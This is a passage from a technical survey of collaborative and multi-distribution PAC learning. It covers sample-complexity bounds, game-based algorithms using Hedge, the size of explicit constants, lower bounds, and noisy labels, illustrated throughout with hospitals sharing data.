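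If the learner hasn't seen a condition that occurs at a hospital, it has to guess the label, and a wrong guess gives an error of 2ε. The chance of missing such a condition in n examples from that hospital is about e^(−2εn). To succeed at all k hospitals with probability 1 − δ, the learner must keep the chance of failure at each one to about δ/k, which takes n of order ln(k/δ)/ε. The total across hospitals is k·ln(k/δ)/ε examples, while a single distribution with d = k takes only about k/ε for fixed δ.

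The coin toss is essential. If every condition occurred, the learner could stop at each hospital after seeing one case, which takes 1/(2ε) examples on average, and the logarithm would disappear. But about half the hospitals have no cases, and the learner has to keep sampling there until it can be confident that it hasn't missed cases by chance.

The argument is weaker when d is much larger than k. Learning a single distribution takes (d + ln(1/δ))/ε samples, where the logarithm is added to d, not multiplied by it. If d rare conditions are divided equally among k hospitals, each hospital needs (d/k + ln(k/δ))/ε samples, and all of them together need (d + k·ln(k/δ))/ε. For d far above k·ln k, this is about d/ε, so the argument doesn't rule out a constant overhead. Chen and colleagues state a stronger lower bound of max(d·ln k, k·ln d)/ε for every k and d, which would make their algorithm optimal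 whenever k is at most a fixed power of d. Later papers don't treat the d·ln k term as settled. Awasthi and colleagues asked in 2023 whether it is necessary, and Deng and Qiao (2024), in *Collaborative Learning with Different Labeling Functions*, still list this as an open problem, even in the realizable setting. If the term is unnecessary, covering more distributions takes almost no extra samples when the hypothesis class is complex enough.

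Haghtalab and colleagues proved in 2025 that the number of rounds must also grow almost as fast as log k to keep the total sample size near d + k.

### Hospitals that send bad data

All these algorithms rely on every source being honest. *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?* (Qiao, 2018) considers a speech recogniser trained on recordings from many users, some of whom work for a competitor and send misleading labels. Up to b of the k sources may send arbitrary data, and the learner's guarantee has to hold only for the honest ones.

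A single shared classifier is then impossible, even with b = 1 and unlimited data. Suppose hospital 1 reports label 1 for a condition, hospital 2 reports label 0, and no other hospital sees it. One of the two is lying, but the data are the same whichever one it is. A shared classifier can match only one of the two reports, and half the time it matches the liar's. A personalised learner can give each hospital a classifier that matches its own reports, so the honest hospital gets a correct one.

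For personalised predictors, Qiao adapts the halving algorithm. In each round the learner looks for a hypothesis that fits all the data from at least 90% of the remaining sources. As long as at most a tenth of the remaining sources can be dishonest, such a hypothesis exists and is accurate for at least half of those sources. The learner tests it and removes the sources where it passes. Once fewer than 10b sources remain, more than a tenth of them could be dishonest, so the learner handles each one separately. The overhead is of order b + ln k when k is at most of order d. With 50 hospitals, two of them dishonest, the collaborative rounds continue while at least 20 hospitals remain, and the learner handles up to 19 separately.

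The dependence on b is unavoidable. Suppose one honest hospital has patients whose labels take d/ε examples to learn, and b dishonest hospitals imitate it, each with its own random labels. The other honest hospitals have no data on these patients. The learner can't tell which of the b + 1 hospitals is honest, so it has to learn all b + 1 sets of labels.

Computing time is a more serious problem than the amount of data. Qiao's algorithm searches through exponentially many sets of sources to find a large one whose data agree. This task is at least as hard as finding a large clique in a graph (a set of points that are all connected to one another). Qiao conjectures that when the number of liars grows as a power of k, no algorithm with a reasonable running time can have an overhead much below k.

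### Several correct labelings

Honest hospitals can also disagree, for example if they use different diagnostic criteria. Deng and Qiao replace the single perfect hypothesis with m hypotheses and assume that, for each distribution, at least one of them is accurate. The learner isn't given these hypotheses or the match between hypotheses and hospitals. It returns a predictor for each hospital.

They add the hospital's identity to the input, as in ordinary personalised learning, but a member of the enlarged class now consists of only m hypotheses from H and a list assigning one of them to each hospital. If H is finite with 2^d members, there are (2^d)^m ways to choose the hypotheses and m^k ways to assign them. The logarithm of the total is md + k·log m, and Deng and Qiao prove that the VC dimension of the enlarged class is of this order even when H is infinite. Some member of this class is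 accurate everywhere, so the halving algorithm works again. It needs about

(md + k)/ε

examples, up to logarithmic factors. With 50 hospitals, two sets of criteria, d = 100 and ε = 0.05, this is 5,000, compared with 3,000 if all the hospitals agreed and 100,000 for separate learning. If m = k, the hospitals have nothing in common and the saving disappears. The learner doesn't need to know m, because it can start with a small guess and raise it when the guess proves too low, at the cost of a constant factor.

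The difficulty is again computational. Dividing the hospitals into m groups that could each share a hypothesis is a form of graph colouring. For m ≥ 3, Deng and Qiao prove that finding a member of the enlarged class that fits the data is NP-hard for any H whose VC dimension can grow. For m = 2, it is NP-hard for some classes. An efficient algorithm may still exist if it works differently, for example by using more than m hypotheses. The problem becomes much easier if all the hospitals see the same mix of patients and differ only in how they label them. A classifier learned at one hospital then works at every other hospital that labels patients the same way, and m calls to an ordinary ERM routine are enough.

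### When no hypothesis is perfect

The multiplicative-weights method also works when the best hypothesis has some error, OPT. Nguyễn and Zakynthinou increase each weight in proportion to the observed error, instead of doubling it after a failure. For a constant α between 0 and 1, the resulting vote has an error of at most (2 + α)·OPT + ε on every distribution. The sample bound depends on d, k and ε as before, and also grows as 1/α⁴.

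The factor of 2 comes from voting. If every hypothesis is wrong about 10% of patients, their mistakes can all fall on the same 20% of patients, with half of the hypotheses wrong about each one. If ties then go the wrong way, the vote is wrong about that entire 20%. Choosing one of the hypotheses at random for each prediction avoids this, because the expected error is then the average of their errors. Nguyễn and Zakynthinou bound this expected error by (1 + α)·OPT + ε, but the number of examples grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Multi-distribution learning requires an error of at most OPT + ε, and both bounds exceed this because they multiply OPT by a constant above 1. If OPT is 10%, the voting guarantee allows an error of more than 20%.

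## The general case: a game between a learner and an adversary

To reduce the error from a multiple of OPT to OPT + ε, the learner has to balance the errors across hospitals, because a change that lowers the error at one may raise it at another. Haghtalab and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most algorithms for the agnostic setting handle this conflict by simulating a game between two players.

### The game

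The learner picks a hypothesis h from H, and an imaginary adversary picks one of the k distributions. The learner loses err(h, D_i) and the adversary gains the same amount, so the game is zero-sum. Both players may randomise. If the adversary randomises, its choice is a list of weights w = (w₁, …, w_k) that add up to 1, which defines a mixture of hospitals. The error of h on this mixture, err(h, w), is the weighted average of its errors on the k distributions.

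A random choice of hypothesis is a randomised predictor, which draws a hypothesis afresh for each prediction.

Here is a small game with two hospitals and two hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Error at hospital A | Error at hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 10% | 40% |
| h₂ | 30% | 20% |

OPT is 30%, which h₂ achieves. But a predictor that uses h₁ a quarter of the time and h₂ otherwise has an error of 25% at both hospitals. No way of randomising between them does better, because both hypotheses err on exactly 25% of patients in an equal mixture of the two hospitals. The lowest worst-case error that a randomised predictor can guarantee therefore equals the highest error that the adversary can force by choosing a mixture. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees such an equality in every finite zero-sum game, and the shared number is called the value of the game. The value is never above OPT,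 because the learner can always play its best single hypothesis.

If the learner knew the table, it could compute the balance point directly. But it only has samples, so it looks for the balance point by playing the game many times.

### Regret and the Hedge update

In round t, the adversary plays weights w_t and the learner plays a hypothesis h_t. A player's regret after T rounds compares its total result with that of the best single move, repeated in every round:

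learner's regret = Σ_t err(h_t, w_t) − min_h Σ_t err(h, w_t),

adversary's regret = max_i Σ_t err(h_t, D_i) − Σ_t err(h_t, w_t).

Suppose that both regrets are at most εT, and let ĥ be the predictor that picks one of h₁, …, h_T at random for each prediction. Then for every distribution D_i,

err(ĥ, D_i) = (1/T)·Σ_t err(h_t, D_i)

≤ (1/T)·Σ_t err(h_t, w_t) + ε

≤ min_h (1/T)·Σ_t err(h, w_t) + 2ε

≤ OPT + 2ε.

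The first inequality uses the adversary's low regret and the second uses the learner's. The third holds because the hypothesis that achieves OPT has an error of at most OPT on every D_i, and therefore on every mixture. To reach OPT + ε, the learner runs the game with ε/2. According to Awasthi and colleagues, every algorithm known in early 2023 fits this template.

The adversary can keep its regret low with Hedge, an algorithm that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1997. The weights start out equal. After each round, Hedge multiplies w_i by exp(η·err(h_t, D_i)) and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again. The step size η controls how fast they move. This is a gentler form of the multiplicative weights in collaborative PAC learning, which double after a failure. Whatever the learner does, the adversary's regret is at most

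(ln k)/η + ηT.

With η = ε/2 and T = 4·ln k/ε², this equals εT. For 50 hospitals and ε = 0.05, the game lasts about 6,300 rounds with a step size of 0.025. If the error at one hospital is 20 percentage points higher than at all the others, its weight grows by only about 0.5% per round, so it takes about 140 rounds to double from 2% to 4%.

The learner's task is easier if it sees w_t before it moves, because it can then play a best response, the hypothesis with the lowest error on the current mixture. Its regret then can't be positive. In the game above, the best response is h₁ when A has more than half of the weight and h₂ when it has less. A round of h₁ shifts weight towards B, where its error is 30 points higher. A round of h₂ shifts weight back towards A, but only a third as far, because its error on A is only 10 points higher. The weights therefore settle near one half each, and the learner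 plays h₂ about three times as often as h₁. Using the hypothesis from a randomly chosen round gives the 25% predictor.

### Finite classes

In 2022 Haghtalab and colleagues used this game to solve the problem for finite classes. In their algorithm both players run Hedge, so the learner keeps a weight on every hypothesis in H. The sample complexity depends on how many examples the players need to make their updates.

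The learner needs the error of every hypothesis on one mixture. A single example from that mixture gives an unbiased estimate of all these errors, but it is of no use after the mixture changes. The adversary needs the error of one predictor on every distribution, which takes k examples, one from each hospital. These examples don't depend on what either player has done, so the adversary can reuse them. Haghtalab and colleagues reuse each set for k rounds, which brings the average to two new examples per round, one for each player. If the adversary drew a new set every round, the two players would need k + 1 examples per round.

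An error rate estimated from one patient is either 0 or 1, which is very noisy. The noise averages out over the rounds because the players choose their strategies for each round before they see its example. Reusing examples creates correlations within each block of k rounds. The proof handles these by splitting the game into k interleaved sequences, each containing one round from every block, so that no example appears twice in the same sequence.

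The number of rounds, and with it the number of examples, is of order

(log|H| + k·log(k/δ))/ε².

The number of hospitals is now added to the complexity of the class instead of multiplying it. The log|H| term also has no factor of ln k, which contradicts the lower bound that Chen and colleagues stated in 2018. Haghtalab and colleagues traced the contradiction to a small error in the 2018 proof and confirmed this with Chen's group.

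The algorithm is impractical for large classes because it must store a weight for every member. A class that can label 100 conditions in every possible way has 2^100 members, which is more weights than any computer can store.

### Two expensive ways to handle infinite classes

Even the class of thresholds is infinite, so a bound that depends on log|H| doesn't apply to it. The learner can instead replace H with a finite cover. It draws about d/ε examples from a distribution and keeps one hypothesis for each way that H can label them. Two hypotheses that disagree on more than a fraction ε of inputs almost certainly disagree somewhere in the sample, so every hypothesis in H agrees with some member of the cover on all but a fraction ε of inputs. By Sauer's lemma, the logarithm of the cover's size is about d, up to a logarithmic factor. The learner can then run the finite algorithm on the cover.

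The difficulty is that a good stand-in at one hospital may behave quite differently at another. The learner therefore has to take d/ε examples from each hospital, and the total becomes

(d + k)/ε² + dk/ε.

With d = 100, k = 50 and ε = 0.05, this is 160,000 instead of 60,000. The extra term dominates until ε falls below (d + k)/(dk), which is 3% here and 0.2% when d and k are both 1,000.

Covering the equal mixture of all the hospitals would take only d/ε examples, but a stand-in that is wrong on a fraction ε of the mixture could be wrong on a fraction kε of one hospital. For personalised predictors, Awasthi and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the weight the adversary can give any hospital to twice its equal share. The stand-ins are then wrong on at most a fraction 2ε of any mixture the adversary can choose. The restricted game also produces a predictor that is good enough for at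 least half of the hospitals, because if it failed at more than half, the adversary could spread its weight equally over those and win. The learner can then finish by halving, as in collaborative PAC learning. This again gives different hospitals different predictors, so it doesn't solve the centralised problem.

The other remedy does without a cover. In each round, the learner draws d/ε² new examples from the current mixture and plays the hypothesis with the lowest empirical error. There are about ln k/ε² rounds, so the total is about

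d/ε⁴ + k/ε².

For the same numbers, this comes to 16 million examples, eight times as many as learning each hospital separately. This method needs fewer examples than separate learning only when k exceeds 1/ε², or 400 hospitals.

The proof by Awasthi and colleagues shows where the extra 1/ε² comes from. Relaxing the guarantee to (1 + α)·OPT + ε makes the first term d/(α²ε²). The method is therefore nearly optimal for constant α, and the full extra factor of 1/ε² arises only when α has to shrink to ε to remove the excess multiple of OPT.

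### The open problem of 2023

Both remedies fall short of the (d + k)/ε² that seemed possible. At the Conference on Learning Theory in 2023, Awasthi and colleagues asked whether

(d·ln k + k·ln(k/δ))/ε²

examples are enough for every class of VC dimension d. They also explained why the obvious ideas fail. For some related problems, researchers can turn a realizable learner into an agnostic one by running it on every possible labeling of the sample and keeping the best result. Here the labels also determine which hospital the learner samples next, so there is no fixed sample to relabel.

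Proofs about such games usually bound each player's regret separately, against any opponent. Awasthi and colleagues state that this approach cannot work for VC classes, which is a more basic obstacle. A learner might face a sequence of distributions, only k of them distinct, and train each round's hypothesis on data from the distributions seen so far. If it draws N examples in total, some sequence forces an average regret of order √(dk/N). To reduce this to ε, the learner needs dk/ε² examples, which the game was supposed to avoid. This is true even if a single classifier is optimal on all k distributions.

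Thresholds show how this can happen. Suppose a disease is present when a test score reaches some unknown cut-off, and the recorded diagnoses are only slightly more reliable than coin tosses. Every patient at hospital 1 scores 50. Every patient at hospital 2 scores 25 if the cut-off is below 50, and 75 otherwise. Hospital 3's patients all score at the midpoint of the remaining range, and so on. At each new hospital, the earlier data leave it equally likely that the patients have the disease or don't, so the learner needs about 1/ε² new examples there. With d separate tests, each with its own cut-off, it needs about d/ε² at every hospital. The scores at hospital 2 reveal the right answer for hospital 1, but in this sequence they arrive too late to help.

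The Littlestone dimension of a class measures how long an opponent can continue this kind of questioning. It is infinite for thresholds, although their VC dimension is 1. When the dimension is finite, the 2022 bound holds with it in place of log|H|.

In the bad sequence, the adversary puts all its weight on each hospital in turn. An adversary that runs Hedge starts from equal weights and takes small steps, so it may never produce such a sequence. Awasthi and colleagues concluded that a proof would have to use facts about how the adversary behaves.

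### Keeping the data from round to round

Such a proof appeared at the end of the same year. In the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, the adversary runs Hedge and the learner plays best responses, as in the method whose sample complexity is d/ε⁴, but the learner keeps all its training data. It has a separate store of examples for each hospital and a target number N. Each round has four steps.

1. Compare each hospital's current weight with the weight for which the learner last filled its store. If any weight has at least doubled, raise these reference weights to the current ones wherever those are higher, and add new examples until each store holds N times the hospital's reference weight.
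2. Find the hypothesis h_t with the lowest weighted empirical error on everything in the stores.
3. Draw a few fresh examples from each hospital to estimate the error of h_t there. The number is k times the largest weight that the hospital has had so far, rounded up.
4. Update the weights with Hedge.

The final predictor picks one of the h_t at random.

The size of the stores follows from a calculation of variance. With n_i examples from hospital i, the learner estimates err(h, w) by multiplying each hospital's empirical error by its weight and adding up the results. The variance of this estimate is at most

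w₁²/n₁ + … + w_k²/n_k.

If n_i = N·w_i, the sum is 1/N, so the stores are as informative as N examples from the mixture. Under the doubling rule, each store always holds at least half the examples its current weight requires. This at most doubles the variance, and the learner does not have to add examples after every small change in the weights.

With fresh data in each round, N = d/ε² would be enough. If the rounds reuse stored examples, the current weights depend on those examples, so the estimates must be accurate for all possible weights simultaneously. The chance that one estimate is off by more than ε is roughly exp(−ε²N/2). Up to logarithms in the exponent, there are e^d meaningfully different hypotheses and e^k lists of weights. The chance that any estimate is off by more than ε is therefore at most roughly e^(d+k)·exp(−ε²N/2), which becomes small once N is of order (d + k)/ε², only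 k/ε² more than a single round needs.

How much data do the stores hold at the end? The learner never throws examples away, so hospital i's store grows to about N times the largest weight that the hospital ever receives. In total this is N·S, where

S = max_t w₁ + … + max_t w_k,

the sum of each hospital's largest weight over the whole game. The fresh examples in step 3 add up to about k·S per round, or k·S·ln k/ε² over the game, so they depend on S in the same way. The sample complexity is therefore about S·(d + k)/ε².

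With N = 60,000 and 50 hospitals, every weight starts at 2%, each store holds 1,200 examples, and S = 1. If hospital 50 proves difficult and its weight rises to 40%, its store grows to 24,000 examples and the total to 82,800. If every other hospital's weight also reached 40% at some point, each would need 24,000 examples, and the total would reach 1.2 million. In the bad sequence of thresholds, every hospital's weight reaches 100% at some point, so S equals k and the saving disappears.

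### Why the largest weights add up to so little

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, S is at most a fixed power of a logarithm (polylogarithmic). This is the hardest part of their paper, but a simple case illustrates the idea.

The number of hospitals that can ever reach a weight of 1/4 depends on how fast weights grow. The step size is proportional to ε, so a weight growing at full speed would double in about 1/ε rounds. Growth is much slower because a hospital gains weight only while its error is above the mixture's average, and the learner's best responses take more account of the hospital as its weight grows. Zhang and colleagues measure how far the weights have moved by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and show that it typically grows by at most about ε² per round. A rise from 1/8 to 1/4 requires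 a divergence of constant size, so it takes about 1/ε² rounds.

The game lasts only about ln k/ε² rounds, and at most eight hospitals can have a weight of 1/8 or more at the same time. The game can therefore contain at most 8·ln k climbs from 1/8 to 1/4, up to a constant, so the number of hospitals that ever reach 1/4 is at most of order ln k. Weights can move faster while the adversary's mixture is still far from the hardest one. In those rounds the learner's error is well below the value of the game, and the bound on the adversary's regret limits how often this can happen.

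For small weights, the same count gives too loose a bound. A hospital's weight takes at least about p/ε² rounds to climb from p to 2p, and about 1/p hospitals can climb at once, so the count allows about (ln k)/p² hospitals to reach 2p. Each contributes about p to S, so together they could contribute as much as (ln k)/p. To keep S small, the number of hospitals that reach 2p must be closer to (ln k)/p.

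The missing factor comes from hospitals that climb together. If m hospitals climb over the same stretch of rounds, their combined weight goes from mp to 2mp, which takes m times as long as a single climb. If different groups climb one after another, the number of hospitals that fit into the game is of order ln k/p, as required. In an actual run the climbs overlap irregularly, so the proof selects hospitals that can be sorted into groups with separate time intervals, and shows that the selection keeps at least a 1/polylog fraction of them. Each level of weight (1/2, 1/4, and so on down to about 1/k) then contributes a polylogarithmic amount to S, and there are about log₂ k levels.

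The final bound on S is of order log⁸(k/(δε)), and the sample complexity is of order

(d·log(kd/ε) + k·log(k/(δε)))/ε² · log⁸(k/(δε)).

This matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm also resolves a second question from the 2023 list, about computing time. It uses H only through calls to an ERM routine, so it never needs a cover or a weight for each hypothesis. Its predictor's worst-case error is within ε of the value of the game, which is 25% in the example with two hospitals, compared with 30% for OPT. However, the predictor is random, and Zhang and colleagues show that a deterministic choice from H can increase the number of samples needed by a factor of k.

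### A recursive solution

Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, independently reached nearly the same bound at about the same time. Peng draws new data in each round but shortens the game, while Zhang and colleagues keep the long game and reduce the number of samples each round needs.

The number of rounds depends on the game's width, which is the range of the errors that Hedge receives in a round. If the errors at all hospitals are within a range B of one another, the adversary's regret is at most 2B·√(T·ln k), so the number of rounds can shrink in proportion to B². The simple method that uses (d + k)/ε⁴ samples allows any errors from 0 to 1. Peng narrows the range by running this method inside each round, at the coarser accuracy √ε. One inner run uses (d + k)/(√ε)⁴ = (d + k)/ε² samples, no more than an ordinary round, and its predictor has error at most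 OPT + √ε at every hospital. Peng then raises every error below OPT − √ε to that level, which leaves a range of 2√ε.

Raising the low errors is risky because it can make the learner appear to do worse on the mixture than it does. Let OPT be 50% and ε be 0.01, so that √ε is 10%. A predictor might have an error of 0 at hospitals with 20% of the weight and 60% at the others. Its average error is 48%, which is below OPT, but raising the zeros to 40% increases the average to 56%. Peng therefore filters the hypothesis class before each inner run, removing any hypothesis whose error is more than a few multiples of ε above OPT on some group of hospitals with at least half of the weight. In the example, the hospitals with a 60% error have 80% of the weight, so no predictor built from the remaining hypotheses could have these errors. The filter never removes the hypothesis that achieves OPT, because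 its error is at most OPT on every group.

With the smaller range, about 1/ε rounds are enough, and the sample bound falls from (d + k)/ε⁴ to (d + k)/ε³. The improved method can then serve as the inner method, at accuracy ε^(2/3), which lowers the exponent to 8/3. After r levels the exponent is 2 + 2/r, which approaches 2, but each level also multiplies the bound by about log² k. For k = 50 and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants, two levels are best, because the lower exponent from a third would reduce the bound by a factor of less than 3, while the extra logarithms would increase it by a factor of about 15. With the best number of levels, the bound is (d + k)/ε² times a factor that grows slightly faster than a polylogarithm but more slowly than any fixed power of k/ε.

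The method requires an approximate value of OPT, so Peng tries a grid of guesses, first coarse and then fine. Computing time is a greater problem, because the filter goes through all 2^k groups of hospitals, about 10¹⁵ for k = 50. Checking that many groups adds little to the required sample size, which grows only logarithmically with the number of groups.

### Predictions other than 0 and 1

VC dimension applies only to predictors with two possible outputs. Zhang and colleagues extend their result to other predictors using Rademacher complexity. Each of n randomly drawn examples gets a random sign, +1 or −1, and each hypothesis is scored by its average of sign times loss. The Rademacher complexity is the expected value of the highest score. A flexible class can match random signs well, so its complexity is high, though it falls as n increases. For a class of VC dimension d, the complexity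 is at most √(2d·ln(en/d)/n).

The sample bound keeps the term k/ε² and the polylogarithmic factor, but replaces d/ε² with the number of examples at which the Rademacher complexity falls below a small multiple of ε. This requires the learner to know a bound on the complexity that holds for every mixture of the k distributions, not only for each distribution separately. Suppose each of 50 hospitals has 100 conditions of its own and H can label all of them freely. At any one hospital, H is only as complex as a class with d = 100, but on an equal mixture of all 50 it is as complex as a class with d = 5,000, and the learner faces 50 unrelated problems.

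A further extension allows R different loss functions at each hospital, such as one for missed diagnoses and another for false alarms. The number of examples needed then grows with R only as a power of log R.

### The constants

The comparison between 60,000 and 2,000,000 examples leaves out constants and logarithms. Zhang and colleagues state theirs explicitly, so it is possible to put them back. Their target for the stores is

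N = 4000·(k·ln(k/ε₁) + d·ln(kd/ε₁) + ln(1/δ))/ε₁², where ε₁ = ε/100.

With d = 100, k = 50 and ε = δ = 0.05, N is about 3.5 × 10¹³. The learner draws this many examples before it fits its first hypothesis. N is larger than 60,000 by the product of three factors: 10,000 from the stricter internal accuracy ε₁, 4,000 from the leading constant, and about 15 from the logarithms.

The total is N·S. Because no weight exceeds 1, S is at most k, which is 50 here. The theorem's polylogarithmic bound on S is much weaker for these numbers. Its explicit version has a leading constant of 2 × 10⁸ and comes to about 4 × 10¹⁷. It improves on the trivial bound S ≤ k only when there are more than about 10²¹ distributions.

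Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning*, change the algorithm's settings and obtain (d + k)·(OPT + ε)/ε², up to logarithmic factors. This formula covers both the realizable and agnostic cases, though the learner must know OPT in advance. When OPT = 0, their version of N is about 1.2 × 10¹⁰, which is roughly 3,000 times smaller but still far more than the number of records any hospital has.

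A fair comparison needs constants for the other methods too. The class of all labelings of 100 conditions has d = 100 and 2^100 members, so every bound applies to it. For separate learning, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how much an average differs from its expected value) gives 2·ln(2k·|H|/δ)/ε² examples per hospital, or about 61,500.

| Method | Without constants and logarithms | With the constants in the proof |
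|---|---|---|
| Separate learning | 2,000,000 | 3.1 million |
| Haghtalab and colleagues, 2022 | 60,000 | 370 million |
| Zhang and colleagues | 60,000 | at least 3.5 × 10¹³ |

For 50 hospitals, the order is reversed, and the naive method has the smallest sample size that any of these proofs supports. The 2022 guarantee requires less data than separate learning only if there are more than 324 hospitals and the class is very large. The guarantee of Zhang and colleagues would require more than a billion hospitals to improve on separate learning, even if S stayed at 1.

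The (d + k)/ε² theorem therefore doesn't show that 60,000 examples, or a few times that number, are enough for a particular set of 50 hospitals. Nor do its large constants show that the algorithm needs 10¹³ examples, because they are upper bounds, and the proof uses loose bounds at almost every step to keep the argument manageable. In experiments, the realizable algorithms worked with far fewer rounds than their proofs required.

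The theorem does show how the data requirement scales, whatever the constants are. If the number of hospitals and the VC dimension both double, separate learning needs four times as much data, while the game needs about twice as much.

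## Lower bounds and the cost of noisy labels

The algorithms of 2023 use about (d + k)/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, and no other algorithm can do much better. Haghtalab and colleagues had already proved in 2022 that every learner needs at least

(d + k·ln(min{d, k}/δ))/ε²

examples in the worst case, up to a constant factor. The bound applies to learners that choose their samples adaptively, and randomised predictors don't escape it. Its two terms come from two different hard problems.

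### One hard distribution

If all k hospitals have the same distribution, multi-distribution learning is ordinary agnostic learning, so it needs at least as many examples as learning from a single distribution.

One example of a hard single distribution has d equally common conditions that H can label in every possible way. Each patient's label is random, with a slight bias that depends on the condition. With ε = 0.01, the label is 1 for either 54% or 46% of the patients with a given condition, and the learner doesn't know which. The best hypothesis gives every condition its more common label and errs on 46% of patients. Giving a condition its less common label raises the error on its patients by eight percentage points, to 54%. Since the learner's overall error may exceed 46% by only one point, it can give at most an eighth of the conditions the wrong label.

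It takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses to find out which way a coin with a bias of order ε leans. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2012) states that, for some constant c, c/ε² tosses of each coin are too few to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability 1/2 + ε. One condition's labels carry no information about another's, so the learner needs about 1/ε² examples for most of the d conditions, or about d/ε² in total.

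*Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026) proves this bound for randomised predictors. With too few examples, reversing one coin's bias hardly changes the data, so the learner must get many of the coins wrong. The theorem also covers overlapping groups, and its constant is about 8 × 10⁻⁸. For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the bound is less than one example, so like the upper bounds it is informative only about scaling.

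The construction also works for every class of VC dimension d, because every such class shatters some set of d inputs. *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model* (2016) also restricts the inputs to a shattered set to get a bound that depends on the class only through d.

### Checking every hospital

The k term remains even when there is almost nothing to learn. Suppose all patients look the same and H contains only two hypotheses, "always 1" and "always 0", so d = 1. At an ordinary hospital, 53% of patients have the label 1. There may be one exceptional hospital where only 41% do. Again let ε = 0.01.

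If there is no exception, "always 1" errs on 47% of patients everywhere, so OPT is 47% and the learner's predictor may err on up to 48%. To stay within that limit, it must answer 1 at least 83% of the time. If there is an exception, "always 1" errs on 59% of patients there, while "always 0" errs on 53% at the ordinary hospitals, so OPT is 53% and the limit is 54%. To stay within that limit at the exceptional hospital, a predictor can answer 1 at most 72% of the time.

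No predictor meets both requirements, so the learner has to find out whether an exception exists. Any of the k hospitals could be the exception, and data from the others don't help. For general ε, the two frequencies are 1/2 + 3ε and 1/2 − 9ε, and telling them apart takes on the order of 1/ε² examples at each hospital, or k/ε² in total.

The logarithm appears because the guarantee must hold for all the hospitals at once. If k is at most d, each hospital can have a condition of its own, with its own biased coin, so the learner has to keep the chance of misjudging each coin to about δ/k. *Adaptive Multiple-Arm Identification* (2017) proves that the number of tosses must grow with the logarithm of one over the failure probability, even if the learner may answer "unknown" up to 90% of the time. Each hospital therefore needs about ln(k/δ)/ε² examples. A simple strategy comes close to this for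 the similar problem of finding the most biased of k coins. According to *Finding a most biased coin with fewest flips* (2012), tossing each coin (4/ε²)·log(k/δ) times is enough if the most biased coin beats the others by ε.

When k is larger than d, there are too few conditions to give each hospital its own, and the proved bound contains ln d instead of ln k.

### The missing logarithm

In 2023 Awasthi and colleagues conjectured an upper bound with the term d·ln k, whereas the lower bound has only d. These terms differ by a factor of ln k, which is 4.6 for 100 hospitals and 13.8 for a million. Awasthi and colleagues asked which bound is right and said they expected the extra logarithm to be necessary. The 2018 proof that seemed to establish this in the realizable setting contains the error that Haghtalab and colleagues found.

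Some classes don't need the extra logarithm. The 2022 bound for finite classes has log|H| in place of d·ln k, and log|H| is only about d for the class of all labelings of d conditions. The constructions above use only such labelings, so they can't show whether any class needs the extra logarithm. A class of VC dimension d that does need d·ln k examples must have at least about k^d members, up to a constant in the exponent.

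Awasthi and colleagues connect this with a 1986 question about compression. A compression scheme keeps a few examples from a sample and uses them to reconstruct the labels of the rest. For thresholds, it is enough to keep the lowest-scoring example with label 1, or to note that there is none. The question is whether every class of VC dimension d has a scheme that keeps at most a constant multiple of d examples. A lower bound of d·ln k + k would be evidence that some classes have no such scheme.

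No one appears to have closed the gap since. Zhang and colleagues answer the other three questions on the 2023 list but not this one. Their upper bound and Peng's both have extra factors larger than ln k.

### Noisy labels and a shared best classifier

Both hard problems above use labels that are close to coin tosses. Hanashiro and colleagues study a case between the agnostic and realizable settings. A single classifier f* in H is the best possible at every hospital, but for every input, the recorded label can differ from f*'s answer with probability at most η < 1/2. The learner may return a separate predictor for each hospital.

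Under random classification noise, every input at a hospital has the same probability of being mislabeled. For example, a clerk might mistype a quarter of all diagnoses, regardless of the patient's condition. Under Massart noise, the probability can vary between inputs as long as it stays below the bound, so labels might be reliable for clear cases and unreliable for borderline ones.

For a single distribution, this kind of noise adds little to the number of examples needed. ERM needs about d/(ε(1 − 2η)) examples, up to logarithmic factors, which is 2d/ε when a quarter of the labels are wrong. The general agnostic rate would be d/ε², because even f* is wrong on 25% of patients.

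Comparing classifiers on the same patients reduces the number of samples needed. Suppose a rival f errs on 26% of patients. Where the two classifiers disagree, f is wrong 75% of the time and f* is wrong 25% of the time, so an excess error of one percentage point means they disagree on 2% of patients. Among 2,000 patients they disagree on roughly 40, and f* matches the recorded label for about 30 of these, which is a clear difference. The total error counts, about 500 and 520, would be much less convincing if they came from two separate samples, because each fluctuates by about 19. On a shared sample, the noise in the other 1,960 labels affects both classifiers equally and cancels.

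It would be natural to expect a cost of (d + k)/ε for k hospitals, as in the realizable setting. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that this is impossible. At a fixed noise rate such as 25%, the cost is

d/ε + k·min(1/ε², d/ε),

up to logarithmic factors.

### Why testing is expensive

Their algorithm is the halving scheme from collaborative PAC learning, so in each round the learner has to identify the hospitals where its new classifier f is nearly optimal. With clean labels, this takes only about 1/ε examples per hospital.

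With noisy labels, the learner has to decide whether f errs on 25% of a hospital's patients or on 26%. It can't use the comparison with f* that let it learn from few samples, because it doesn't know f*. Even if it knows that f* has an error rate of exactly 25%, it doesn't know how many errors f* makes on this particular sample.

The learner can get around this in two ways. It can count f's errors, which takes about 1/ε² examples. Or it can learn a good classifier from that hospital's data alone, which takes about d/ε examples, and then compare f directly with that classifier in place of f*, which takes only another 1/ε. The option that needs fewer examples takes about min(1/ε², d/ε), and the learner needs this many at every hospital. If it chooses the second option everywhere, it has learned each hospital separately, and the shared classifier has saved no examples. The algorithm checks at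 the start whether separate learning would need fewer examples, and switches to it if so.

The table gives the totals for k = 100 and ε = 0.01, without constants or logarithms.

| d | Hoped for: (d + k)/ε | Needed: d/ε + k·min(1/ε², d/ε) | Separate learning: dk/ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15,000 | 505,000 | 500,000 |
| 1,000 | 110,000 | 1,100,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,010,000 | 2,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

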